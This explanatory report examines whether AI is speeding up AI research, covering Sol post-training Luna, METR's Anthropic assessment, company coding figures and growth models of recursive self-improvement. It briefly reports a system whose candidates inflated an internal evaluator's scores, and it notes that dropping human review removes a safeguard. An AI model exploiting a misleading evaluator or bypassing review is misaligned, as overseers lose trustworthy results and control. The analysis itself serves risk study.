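OpenAI has described a case from its own product development in which a researcher gave Sol a short prompt asking it to post-train Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model. Sol found the training configurations, chose the chips, started the run and checked that it was working. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* later added a correction from Jason Liu, an OpenAI employee, who said that most of the configuration already existed from Sol's own post-training and that Sol's task was to adapt it. Liu estimated that this would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps an extra two weeks.

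Sol's work was a useful contribution to a commercial model, but people had designed the recipe and decided to build Luna. Luna is also smaller and weaker than Sol, and much worse at training models, scoring 41.9% on the RSI Index and 29.6% on PostTrainBench Lite.

A-Evolve-Training, another system in Chen and colleagues' survey, post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model in four rounds over several weeks, without human involvement. It chose changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of about 4,000.

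Some candidates reached record scores on the system's internal test without doing better on the external test. The system detected this and began treating high internal scores as a warning sign. This is impressive because the system corrected a misleading evaluator instead of exploiting it. But it needed the external score to detect the problem, and people had set its goal and the range of changes it could make.

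These cases show that agents can do substantial parts of post-training, and sometimes all of it once people have set the goal, but not that the resulting models are better at training the next ones. Most systems built for PostTrainBench improve the agent's harness instead of trying to produce models that are better at training. For example, *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes a rival system, AutoTrainess, as giving agents structured interfaces that incorporate human training expertise.

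*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) tries to train the skill of post-training into a model's weights. RSI-Dojo generates many post-training tasks and records agents working on them, and these records can then serve as training data. Testing whether this produces a better improver would require a version of the ignition test, in which the old and new models each train the same base model with the same compute and harness.

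## How much does AI already speed up research at AI companies?

AI has probably made research at Anthropic substantially faster, but nobody outside the company can check most of the evidence. Google DeepMind, where AI writes a similar share of the code, reported no significant speed-up in October 2026. AI may speed up research more at Anthropic than at Google DeepMind, but the two companies also measured different things.

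### Code, hours and progress

A company can measure how much code AI writes, how much more its researchers get done, or how fast its models improve. The amount of code AI writes can rise a lot while the pace of model improvement rises only a little.

Suppose a researcher's project takes 40 hours, half of it coding. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, those 20 hours become 2.5 and the project takes 22.5 hours, so the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. But the project also needs experiments, and if the company's chips were already fully booked, the results may arrive no sooner.

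*My picture of the present in AI* roughly and informally estimates that AI made engineers 1.6 times as fast but sped up AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times. Progress sped up less because engineering is only part of the human work, and better algorithms require compute for experiments as well as human work. Better algorithms also account for only perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and the rest comes from larger training runs and more spending on data.

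### What Anthropic reported in June

Anthropic reported that, as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Even these counts are rough. If engineers merge eight times as much code as before and Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% would be 1.6 times everything they used to merge. Engineers are unlikely to write more code by hand now than they did before. Anthropic explains that its tracking misses some of Claude's code and that the other 20% includes code generated automatically by other software.

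Anthropic also says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the new code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic did not save four years of labour, because it would not have assigned anyone to the job.

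Anthropic also asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview, its strongest model in March 2026, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold gain would mean Anthropic valued having its AI as much as having technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times the normal speed. The post describes this as very unlikely.

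People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Those developers were less used to AI than Anthropic's staff are, so the error may be smaller at Anthropic.

In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and how its questions were framed, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

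The June essay also gives figures for skills that research needs. Anthropic gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold result as a real-world speedup, because it depends on how much the starting program can be improved.

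Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked models for a next step. A Claude judge with access to how each session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. So the models may be useful for catching mistakes, but these results don't show that they have better judgement than researchers.

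Claude also judged whether coding sessions had succeeded. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. But code can work without being good enough to use. METR's *Notes* report that open-source maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench.

### What eight times as much code implies

The volume of code says little about research by itself, but it says more when combined with how researchers choose to spend their time. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR giving a personal view, uses a standard economic model:

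*research output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)*

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This model assumes that researchers can partly replace other work with code, for example by running a quick test instead of thinking a question through. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double code output, because the other work would still take half of each project's original time. An eightfold rise therefore means researchers now produce more code for each hour of other work.

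Kwa varied how easily code can replace other work. The result hardly changed.

| How easily code replaces other work | Coding speedup needed for 8× code | Time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time away from coding, so coding must have become extremely fast to produce so many lines. If it is a good substitute, researchers spend most of the week coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same amount. These effects nearly cancel out when the amount of code rises about eightfold.

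The model assumes that new code is worth as much as old code, which is its weak point. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase is 4.4-fold. After also adjusting for AI helping less with the most important code, Kwa estimates that output per person is 1.8 to 2.1 times what it was.

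Researchers may also write code just because it has become easy or fun. At METR, Kwa has seen people build elaborate diagrams of a project's tasks that they would never have made by hand. Kwa's estimate for Anthropic is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree. METR (2026) cautions that it is hard to infer research productivity from the amount of code produced.

To get from individual output to the pace of research, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

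*pace of research = (labour)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45*

If researchers got 2.5 times as much done with the same compute, research would move about 1.7 times as fast. To double its pace, they would have to get 3.5 times as much done. This may be why Anthropic could report eight times as much code and still say in April that AI had not come close to doubling the company's overall pace. The 1.7 figure is rough because the exponents used to calculate it are estimates.

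### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator, then assessed how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

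METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This claim covered only well-specified tasks. AP (2026) made a broader claim, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

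The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score per model. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them Anthropic's own. It uses item response theory, a method that people who design school exams also use. In a common form of the method,

*expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

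where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

In a made-up example where a is 0.1, a model that scores 73% on a test of difficulty 130 and a model that scores 50% on a test of difficulty 140 both have a capability of 140. Researchers can estimate how much harder the second test is from the scores of other models that took both. They can therefore use the index to track progress for years, even as the older tests become too easy.

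To look for acceleration, analysts plot index scores against time and fit two straight lines that meet at a bend. They then divide the slope after the bend by the slope before it. METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 for Anthropic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9, one year brings nearly as much progress as two years did before the bend.

The interval covers random error but not the choices METR made in its analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this gap may exist because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

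Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent unreleased models raised it to 1.9. The added models make it much less likely that Mythos Preview was a single jump with no change in the underlying pace, which was still a plausible explanation based on the public models alone.

Progress can speed up without AI doing any of the research. The research group Epoch AI found that the best scores on its public index had already begun rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found such an acceleration in three of four measures. The exception was a test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent training had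 not focused on. METR's baseline period begins in March 2024, so Anthropic's new pace is twice a rate that was already fast. Still, another change in training methods could have caused some of the rise.

### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. On a simple reading, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thought other factors had probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025.

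*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the obvious alternative explanation, does not explain the acceleration. METR had Anthropic's figures for the compute used in each kind of training. These figures matter because compute can explain the acceleration only if its own growth sped up. If training compute tripled every year both before and after October 2025, it could explain why the index kept rising, but not why it rose faster.

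However, companies also use compute for experiments, separate from the compute that trains the final model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Counting those chips separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

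Suppose AI doubles what researchers get done and the company also doubles its experiment compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, the extra labour makes research 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, and the extra compute makes it 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast. Together they double the pace, and on a logarithmic scale AI accounts for 55% of the speedup. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share attributes 44% to AI.

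Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than from a record of what its researchers used. Chips may have been too scarce or expensive for the company to buy as many as it wanted. If Anthropic bought more chips only because AI had made more experiments worth running, AI would still have caused the whole increase. But Tadepalli is right that AI could not have had the same effect without the extra chips.

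### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information from METR's assessment, and METR was free to disclose that it had. METR states that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic did so because the information could help other developers move faster. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion that no bottleneck is likely to stop further acceleration over the next year.

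Because of the redactions, outsiders must rely on METR's judgement, although METR described what kinds of evidence were missing. The redactions do not make the estimate wrong, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Anthropic's public and private statements differed, which shows why outside access was still valuable. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast (reported in Benzinga, 2026). The company was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

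*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which put its central estimate of the speedup at just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

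The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low but thought those models had plausibly already crossed that threshold.

### Two accounts from Google DeepMind

By contrast, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

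By September, AI was making 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind, according to Huxiu. But only 11.9% of merge requests, the batches of changes that programmers submit for acceptance, counted as fully autonomous, meaning that people had stepped in for fewer than three rounds.

The 88.1% figure measures how often people were involved, not how long they spent. If an engineer sends an agent three one-line replies, the batch counts as non-autonomous, even if the agent saved a week of work. The steady capability index is therefore much stronger evidence against a speed-up than the 88.1% figure.

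AI could have contributed even if the index was steady. If improvements were becoming harder to find, AI might have kept progress from slowing. Google DeepMind's result shows only that any help from AI did not noticeably raise the pace.

Weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes such self-improvement as AI systems helping scientists design, train, debug and improve their successors.

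Both accounts could be true if Kavukcuoglu was counting any help from AI and the October report was about a change in pace. The pace may also have changed since then. But the interview included no new measurement that would overturn the report, and a company that has just released several models has an obvious reason to say they are part of an accelerating process.

### OpenAI's intern and its pretraining record

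In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. An intern takes on tasks that someone else has chosen, which roughly describes GPT-5.6 Sol's work on Luna. How much an intern speeds up research depends on how many such tasks there are and whether they were delaying other work.

OpenAI also uses AI for most of its programming. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the company's models were writing or co-writing about the same share of its code as Claude was at Anthropic. "Co-writing" is a loose term, and Google DeepMind's results show that a high share can coexist with steady progress.

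The more striking evidence came on 22 November, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Like the bits per byte in autoresearch, loss falls as a model predicts text better. The loss on each fragment of text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that fragment coming next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51. OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which the models had not seen.

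METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as developers use more compute and data, would suggest a slowdown. For example, if training can still remove 0.40 of the loss and each tenfold increase in compute removes 10% of what remains of that amount, the first increase cuts the loss by 0.04, the second by 0.036 and the third by 0.032.

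Because the steps shrink, a sevenfold faster fall would require at least seven tenfold increases in the time that one used to take. No company could have bought that ten-million-fold increase, so better training methods or data must explain most of the change, unless something is unusual about the test.

The test may overstate general progress because it uses only code, and training on more or better code would improve the score more than general ability. If earlier models wrote some of the test code, later models might also predict it unusually well. Even if better methods explain the fall in loss, we can't tell from the loss record whether people or AI systems found them. A sevenfold faster fall also doesn't mean that research is seven times faster, because one good idea can lower loss a great deal.

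### Why the accounts conflict

The main figures differ in what they measure and in the period they use for comparison.

| Evidence | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code | Code merged per engineer, mid-2026 and 2024 | 8 times as much |
| Anthropic's staff poll | Estimated output with and without AI, March 2026 | 4 times as much |
| METR on Anthropic | Rise in a capability index since October 2025 and in the 19 months before | 1.9 times as fast |
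| Google DeepMind | Rise in its own capability index and its earlier trend | No significant change |
| OpenAI's pretraining | Fall in loss since early 2026 and from 2022 to 2025 | 7 times as fast |

Only METR's figure for Anthropic and Google DeepMind's index measure roughly the same thing, and they conflict. This may be because the companies build their indexes from different tests, and an index based on tasks that recent training has targeted will rise faster. The difference could also be real. *My picture of the present in AI* guessed in an earlier comparison that Google DeepMind's AI helped its researchers much less because its models were worse at coding and machine learning research. It added that many of those researchers might be using Anthropic's models instead, which would make the gap smaller.

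Commercial interests affect all these figures, though not always in the same direction. Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic's June figures were unaudited and came days after it had filed for its share sale, when investors might welcome a large speed-up. But Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling, which also gives it a reason to report a speed-up of slightly less than two times, as it did in August.

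METR had less at stake, and its staff had not expected to find much acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Its assessment is therefore the best evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up. It is much weaker evidence for the 80% figure, a judgement about causes that cannot be settled with the public data. Google DeepMind's steady index is the best evidence that having AI write most of the code does not guarantee faster progress.

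### Separating AI from money, staff and chips

Growth in a company's resources can look like AI speeding up research. If a company increases its number of researchers by 50% and triples its experiment compute in a year, Greenblatt's formula implies that its research would go about twice as fast even with no help from AI (1.5^0.55 × 3^0.45 = 2.05). Monthly records of staff and experiment compute, going back to 2024, would show how much of the acceleration such growth could explain. METR saw some of this information, but the public needs at least the growth rates to check Tadepalli's argument.

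A randomised trial would give a more direct answer. A company could assign some projects to teams with its newest internal model and others to teams with last year's, give both the same experiment compute, and measure how long each took to reach a result fixed in advance. Comparing two models would be easier than comparing AI with no AI. Kwa reports that METR could not run another trial in which some developers had to work without AI, because developers now want it too much.

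The dates on which teams receive a new model could also help show whether AI is causing a speedup. If it is, the teams that get the model first should speed up first, before any change in their staff or chips. If all teams speed up together when a new data centre opens, the cause is more likely to be compute. Companies often test models internally for weeks before release, so they may already have the records to check this.

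Companies could also track how much compute they need to train a model to a fixed level on held-out tests. Better methods reduce this amount, while a larger training budget can produce a better model without reducing it. To find out whether AI produced the better methods, companies would need to record who proposed each change, who built it and how many experiments it took. An agent that only codes researchers' ideas may still speed up research a great deal, but the supply of ideas would limit the speedup.

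## Will the gains compound or run down?

Gains from automated AI research will compound if each improvement speeds up later work by more than the growing difficulty of research slows it down. Published estimates differ on whether this condition holds. Evidence from 2026 has led many forecasters to consider compounding more likely, but AI companies hold most of the data that could settle the question.

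### A model with two exponents

Most forecasts use a model from the economics of growth. S is software efficiency, or how much a fixed set of chips can do with the current algorithms, and R is research effort:

*growth rate of S = constant × R^λ × S^(−β)*

The exponent λ measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, doubling research doubles growth. If λ is lower, researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of S makes the next 1% gain twice as hard.

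While people do the research, R depends on hiring. If AI does it, R rises with S, because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. If R is proportional to S, growth is proportional to S^(λ−β), so it speeds up when r = λ/β is above 1. This condition is the premise that Good left unstated.

Take λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months:

- If β = 0.8, r is 1.25. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long.
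- If β = 1.4, r is 0.71. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, so the next one takes about 1.32 times as long.

| | r = 1.25 | r = 1 | r = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.4 months | 12 months | 15.8 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6.9 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 12 months | 146 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 5.8 years | 10 years | 47 years |

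With r at 1.25, infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. This is called hyperbolic growth, and it cannot continue in the real world. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), notes that friction usually bends such curves into an S shape long before they reach infinity. Nobody knows at what point AI research would slow down in this way.

Progress can continue even if r is below 1. AI researchers might start out working several times as fast as people and then gradually slow down. The model also holds the number of chips fixed, to test whether software alone could keep accelerating. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective compute about tenfold a year, and much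 of that growth would continue even if software gains shrank.

### What is r?

If S and R both grow exponentially, r is the number of times S doubles in a year divided by the number of times R doubles. This gives a way to estimate r from history.

In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the best-known attempt to estimate r, for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They compared the growth of research inputs with studies of how quickly better algorithms had reduced the compute needed for a given result, and concluded that r was probably a little above 1. In a follow-up, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6, centred on 1.2. They thought that fully automating AI research would probably compress more than three years of progress into one, and gave about a 20% chance of more than ten.

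Some of the underlying data came from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who in 2024 estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimate was slightly below 1 for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers keep public records of their tests. It was above 1 for image recognition, with wide margins of error.

The margins are wide partly because researchers disagree on what counts as research effort. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown three- to sixfold a year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. If research effort grew as fast as that compute, r is much lower than if it grew like a workforce that doubles every year.

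| Yearly growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort quadruples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Past data also come from a period when both staff and chips were increasing, so they can't show directly what would happen if AI labour multiplied while the number of chips stayed the same.

After METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, reconsidered his view of three stages of the loop. He concluded that more capable AI supplies much more research labour than he had expected. He changed his view only slightly on whether that labour raises total research effort, since chips could still be a bottleneck, and on how much capability rises with effort. He now thinks accelerating progress is more likely, but that it "could still go either way".

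### Recursive criticality

The standard model assumes that an improvement helps research immediately and that all research happens in one place. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, drops both assumptions. His version of r is

*R_AI = χ × a / σ*

Here, a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, and χ is the share of that potential that survives testing, training and deployment. An agent may write good code, but χ will be low if the code waits weeks for review. σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If all three quantities are constant and there is no delay, R_AI has the same formula as r, with χ × a in place of λ and σ in place of β.

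The effects of a small improvement grow from one development cycle to the next when R_AI is above 1 and fade when it is below 1. In the basic model, hiring more staff or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R_AI. A company can therefore advance very fast without any self-amplification, or pass 1 so gradually that nobody notices.

The delay is the time it takes for an improvement to lead to better research tools. However fast the research goes, the effects of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per cycle. If R_AI is 1.25, the limit is 25% per cycle, which compounds to 56% a year with a six-month cycle and 144% with a three-month cycle. A fixed delay also rules out infinite growth in finite time, because each cycle has to finish before its benefits arrive.

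Burtsev then simulated five cases with a six-month delay and a frontier that gets harder to push as AI approaches it. He set the no-feedback case so that AGI (AI with broad human-level competence) arrives in 24 years, roughly in line with expert surveys. Superintelligence is a higher threshold on the same scale.

| Potential feedback, a | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
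| 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

When a is 0.5, R_AI stays well below 1, but superintelligence still arrives 22 years sooner than it would without feedback. When a is 3, R_AI peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AGI, but feedback still cuts the wait for AGI almost in half. Crossing 1 therefore matters less than it might seem, since feedback too weak to sustain itself can still shorten the wait by decades. Burtsev chose the values of a to illustrate different paths, because no data exist to estimate them.

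Gains that would run down inside one organisation can compound when organisations exchange them, just as an infection that would die out in one town can keep spreading between two. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to further gains 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Gains would shrink each round if the companies worked separately, but with exchange the combined gain is 1.1 times as large each round, so it grows.

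In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three such organisations exchange improvements freely. Although they put in 20% less effort and have longer cycles, they go from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for three secretive laboratories. Burtsev chose the strength of the exchange himself, so the scenario shows only that openness could matter this much. But it suggests that measurements at a single company could miss a loop that runs through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs.

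### Steps that stay slow

Human work is the easiest bottleneck to calculate. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. Those 80 hours become 8 and the other 20 remain, so the project takes 28 hours and is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the AI's share took no time, the project would be only five times as fast. Extending the tenfold speedup to 95 of the 100 hours would make it 6.9 times as fast. Once AI is quick, automating another step helps more than speeding up the steps it already does.

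The cap applies only while humans do the slow steps. Companies can raise it by training models to do those steps or by dropping some of them, such as careful review, though dropping review would also remove a safeguard.

Ideas also get harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that keeping up the pace of Moore's law took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. But chip density doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled only about four times, which makes r about 5. So growing difficulty alone doesn't show that r is below 1, though people often cite the study as evidence that self-improvement will fizzle out. The figure of 5 doesn't carry over to AI, because chips aren't software.

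Training and testing an AI system can also take months, and the system can't help develop its successor until it is ready. This is the delay in Burtsev's model. But a faster kernel or a better harness can go into use within days, so the average delay depends on which kind of improvement matters most.

Finally, new capabilities may need more chips than exist. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as AGI, and available compute grows by about 28% a year. If companies have eight times the compute AGI needs when it arrives, a chip shortage never delays the 11.8-year transition in the table above. If they have twice what it needs, the transition takes nearly 16 years. These assumptions are harsh, since the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade.

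### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

The sharpest disagreement is over how much experiments would limit the gains. If AI supplied a million extra researchers but no extra chips, they would have to share the existing chips to run their experiments.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Greenblatt's formula, described earlier, has an elasticity of 1. With fixed compute, a thousand times as much labour makes research about 45 times as fast, and there is no upper limit. With an elasticity below 1, there is a limit. If labour and compute start out equally important, unlimited labour can make research at most twice as fast at an elasticity of 0.5, and at most 16 times as fast at 0.8. Whether software alone could bring about an explosion therefore depends on small differences in a number that nobody has measured well.

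Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour can replace compute in 2025, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their basic analysis, the two were good substitutes. When they allowed for useful experiments getting bigger as the best models get bigger, they estimated from the same data that labour could hardly replace compute. With only four companies and about a decade of records, they couldn't tell which analysis was right.

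Their two analyses correspond to two views of research. If small experiments are enough, better software reduces the compute each one needs, so the same chips can run more of them. In effect, experiment compute rises with S, just as labour does. If researchers have to test ideas close to full size, experiment compute stays fixed. Greenblatt's formula then raises AI labour only to the power 0.55, which would cut an r of 1.25 to about 0.69.

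There is good evidence that some algorithmic improvements help more in larger models. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues used small models to test many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023, and could explain only a small part of the total gain in efficiency. Most of the gain came from changes that help more as models grow, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A researcher who could run only small experiments might have passed over such a change.

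The 20 improvements that autoresearch found on a small network also worked on one with twice as many layers. This offers some encouragement that results from small experiments may carry over to larger models, but doubling the layers is a small increase compared with the gap between a test model and a commercial one.

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that "scale-dependent" algorithms, which help more in larger training runs, count against a software explosion. In his made-up example, a network design makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and runs 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Anyone who measured progress only at the larger size would credit research with a gain that came partly from having more chips. Davidson concludes that the effect is small, but this depends on his guess that companies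 compare their algorithms every few months, too short a time for compute to grow enough to distort the result much.

The acceleration at Anthropic is a more direct test. The pace of progress roughly doubled although training compute grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra labour barely helps. He points out that it doesn't test the more moderate view that chips would cap research at several times today's pace. The acceleration may not even rule out the extreme view, because experiment compute could have grown faster than usual. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that experiment compute at twice its trend level would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

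A moderate ceiling fits the evidence best. It would allow a large speedup over the next year or two, but not an explosion without new chips.

### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that models are now central to AI development but thinks several kinds of friction will add up. His March 2026 Interconnects essay, *Lossy self-improvement*, argues that friction undermines all three requirements for recursive self-improvement. Models have to keep producing new models in a closed loop, each model has to bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the loop has to keep running without losing efficiency.

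He sees three main sources of friction:

- Agents are good at improving a single score, but a leading model has to do well on many measures at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially in getting there without making the model worse at other things.
- Extra agents help less and less. One researcher can make good use of three or four agents. Some can manage 30 or 40, but few people could think up 300 useful tasks every day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar ideas.
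- People decide who gets the chips. No company, he thinks, is likely to hand billions of dollars' worth of compute to AI systems and leave them to it.

Lambert also remembers the excitement about AutoML when he was a doctoral student. AutoML was software meant to design neural networks automatically, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to achieve more, though he also expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight.

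Readers raised good objections in the comments on Interconnects. One asked whether the friction is permanent or "just today's bottleneck", since models may learn to divide up research and think of tasks for each other. Lambert expects models to hit the same limit as people, but he gives no evidence that they would hit it at the same point. Another reader suggested that a lot of research could be turned into tasks that are easy to check, where companies can use huge numbers of agents with little friction. A third thought "lossy" was the wrong word. It suggests a system that gets better at one thing and worse at others, whereas most of the essay is about bottlenecks. Lambert replied that the idea needed a name to catch on.

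Lambert's forecast of linear progress is hard to test because whether progress looks linear depends on the units. A straight line on a capability index can correspond to exponential growth in effective compute, if each additional point requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The bend that METR found in Anthropic's progress counts against Lambert's suggestion that AI assistance wouldn't change the pace much, but the straight line after the bend is roughly what he predicted.

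His argument about narrow scores has held up better than his argument about parallel agents. Agents that train models still do best when they can specialise in one test, as they did on PostTrainBench. But the number of tasks people can think up matters less as agents learn to delegate to other agents.

### Superintelligence within a year?

The day after METR published its findings, Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts, drew a much more dramatic conclusion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

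1. Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI.
2. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Compute growth hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast. If they used to provide half of all progress, for example, they must now be improving three times as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
3. Better algorithms require labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and compute stays on trend, labour must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
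4. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. By now, it may be equivalent to every researcher working ten times as fast.
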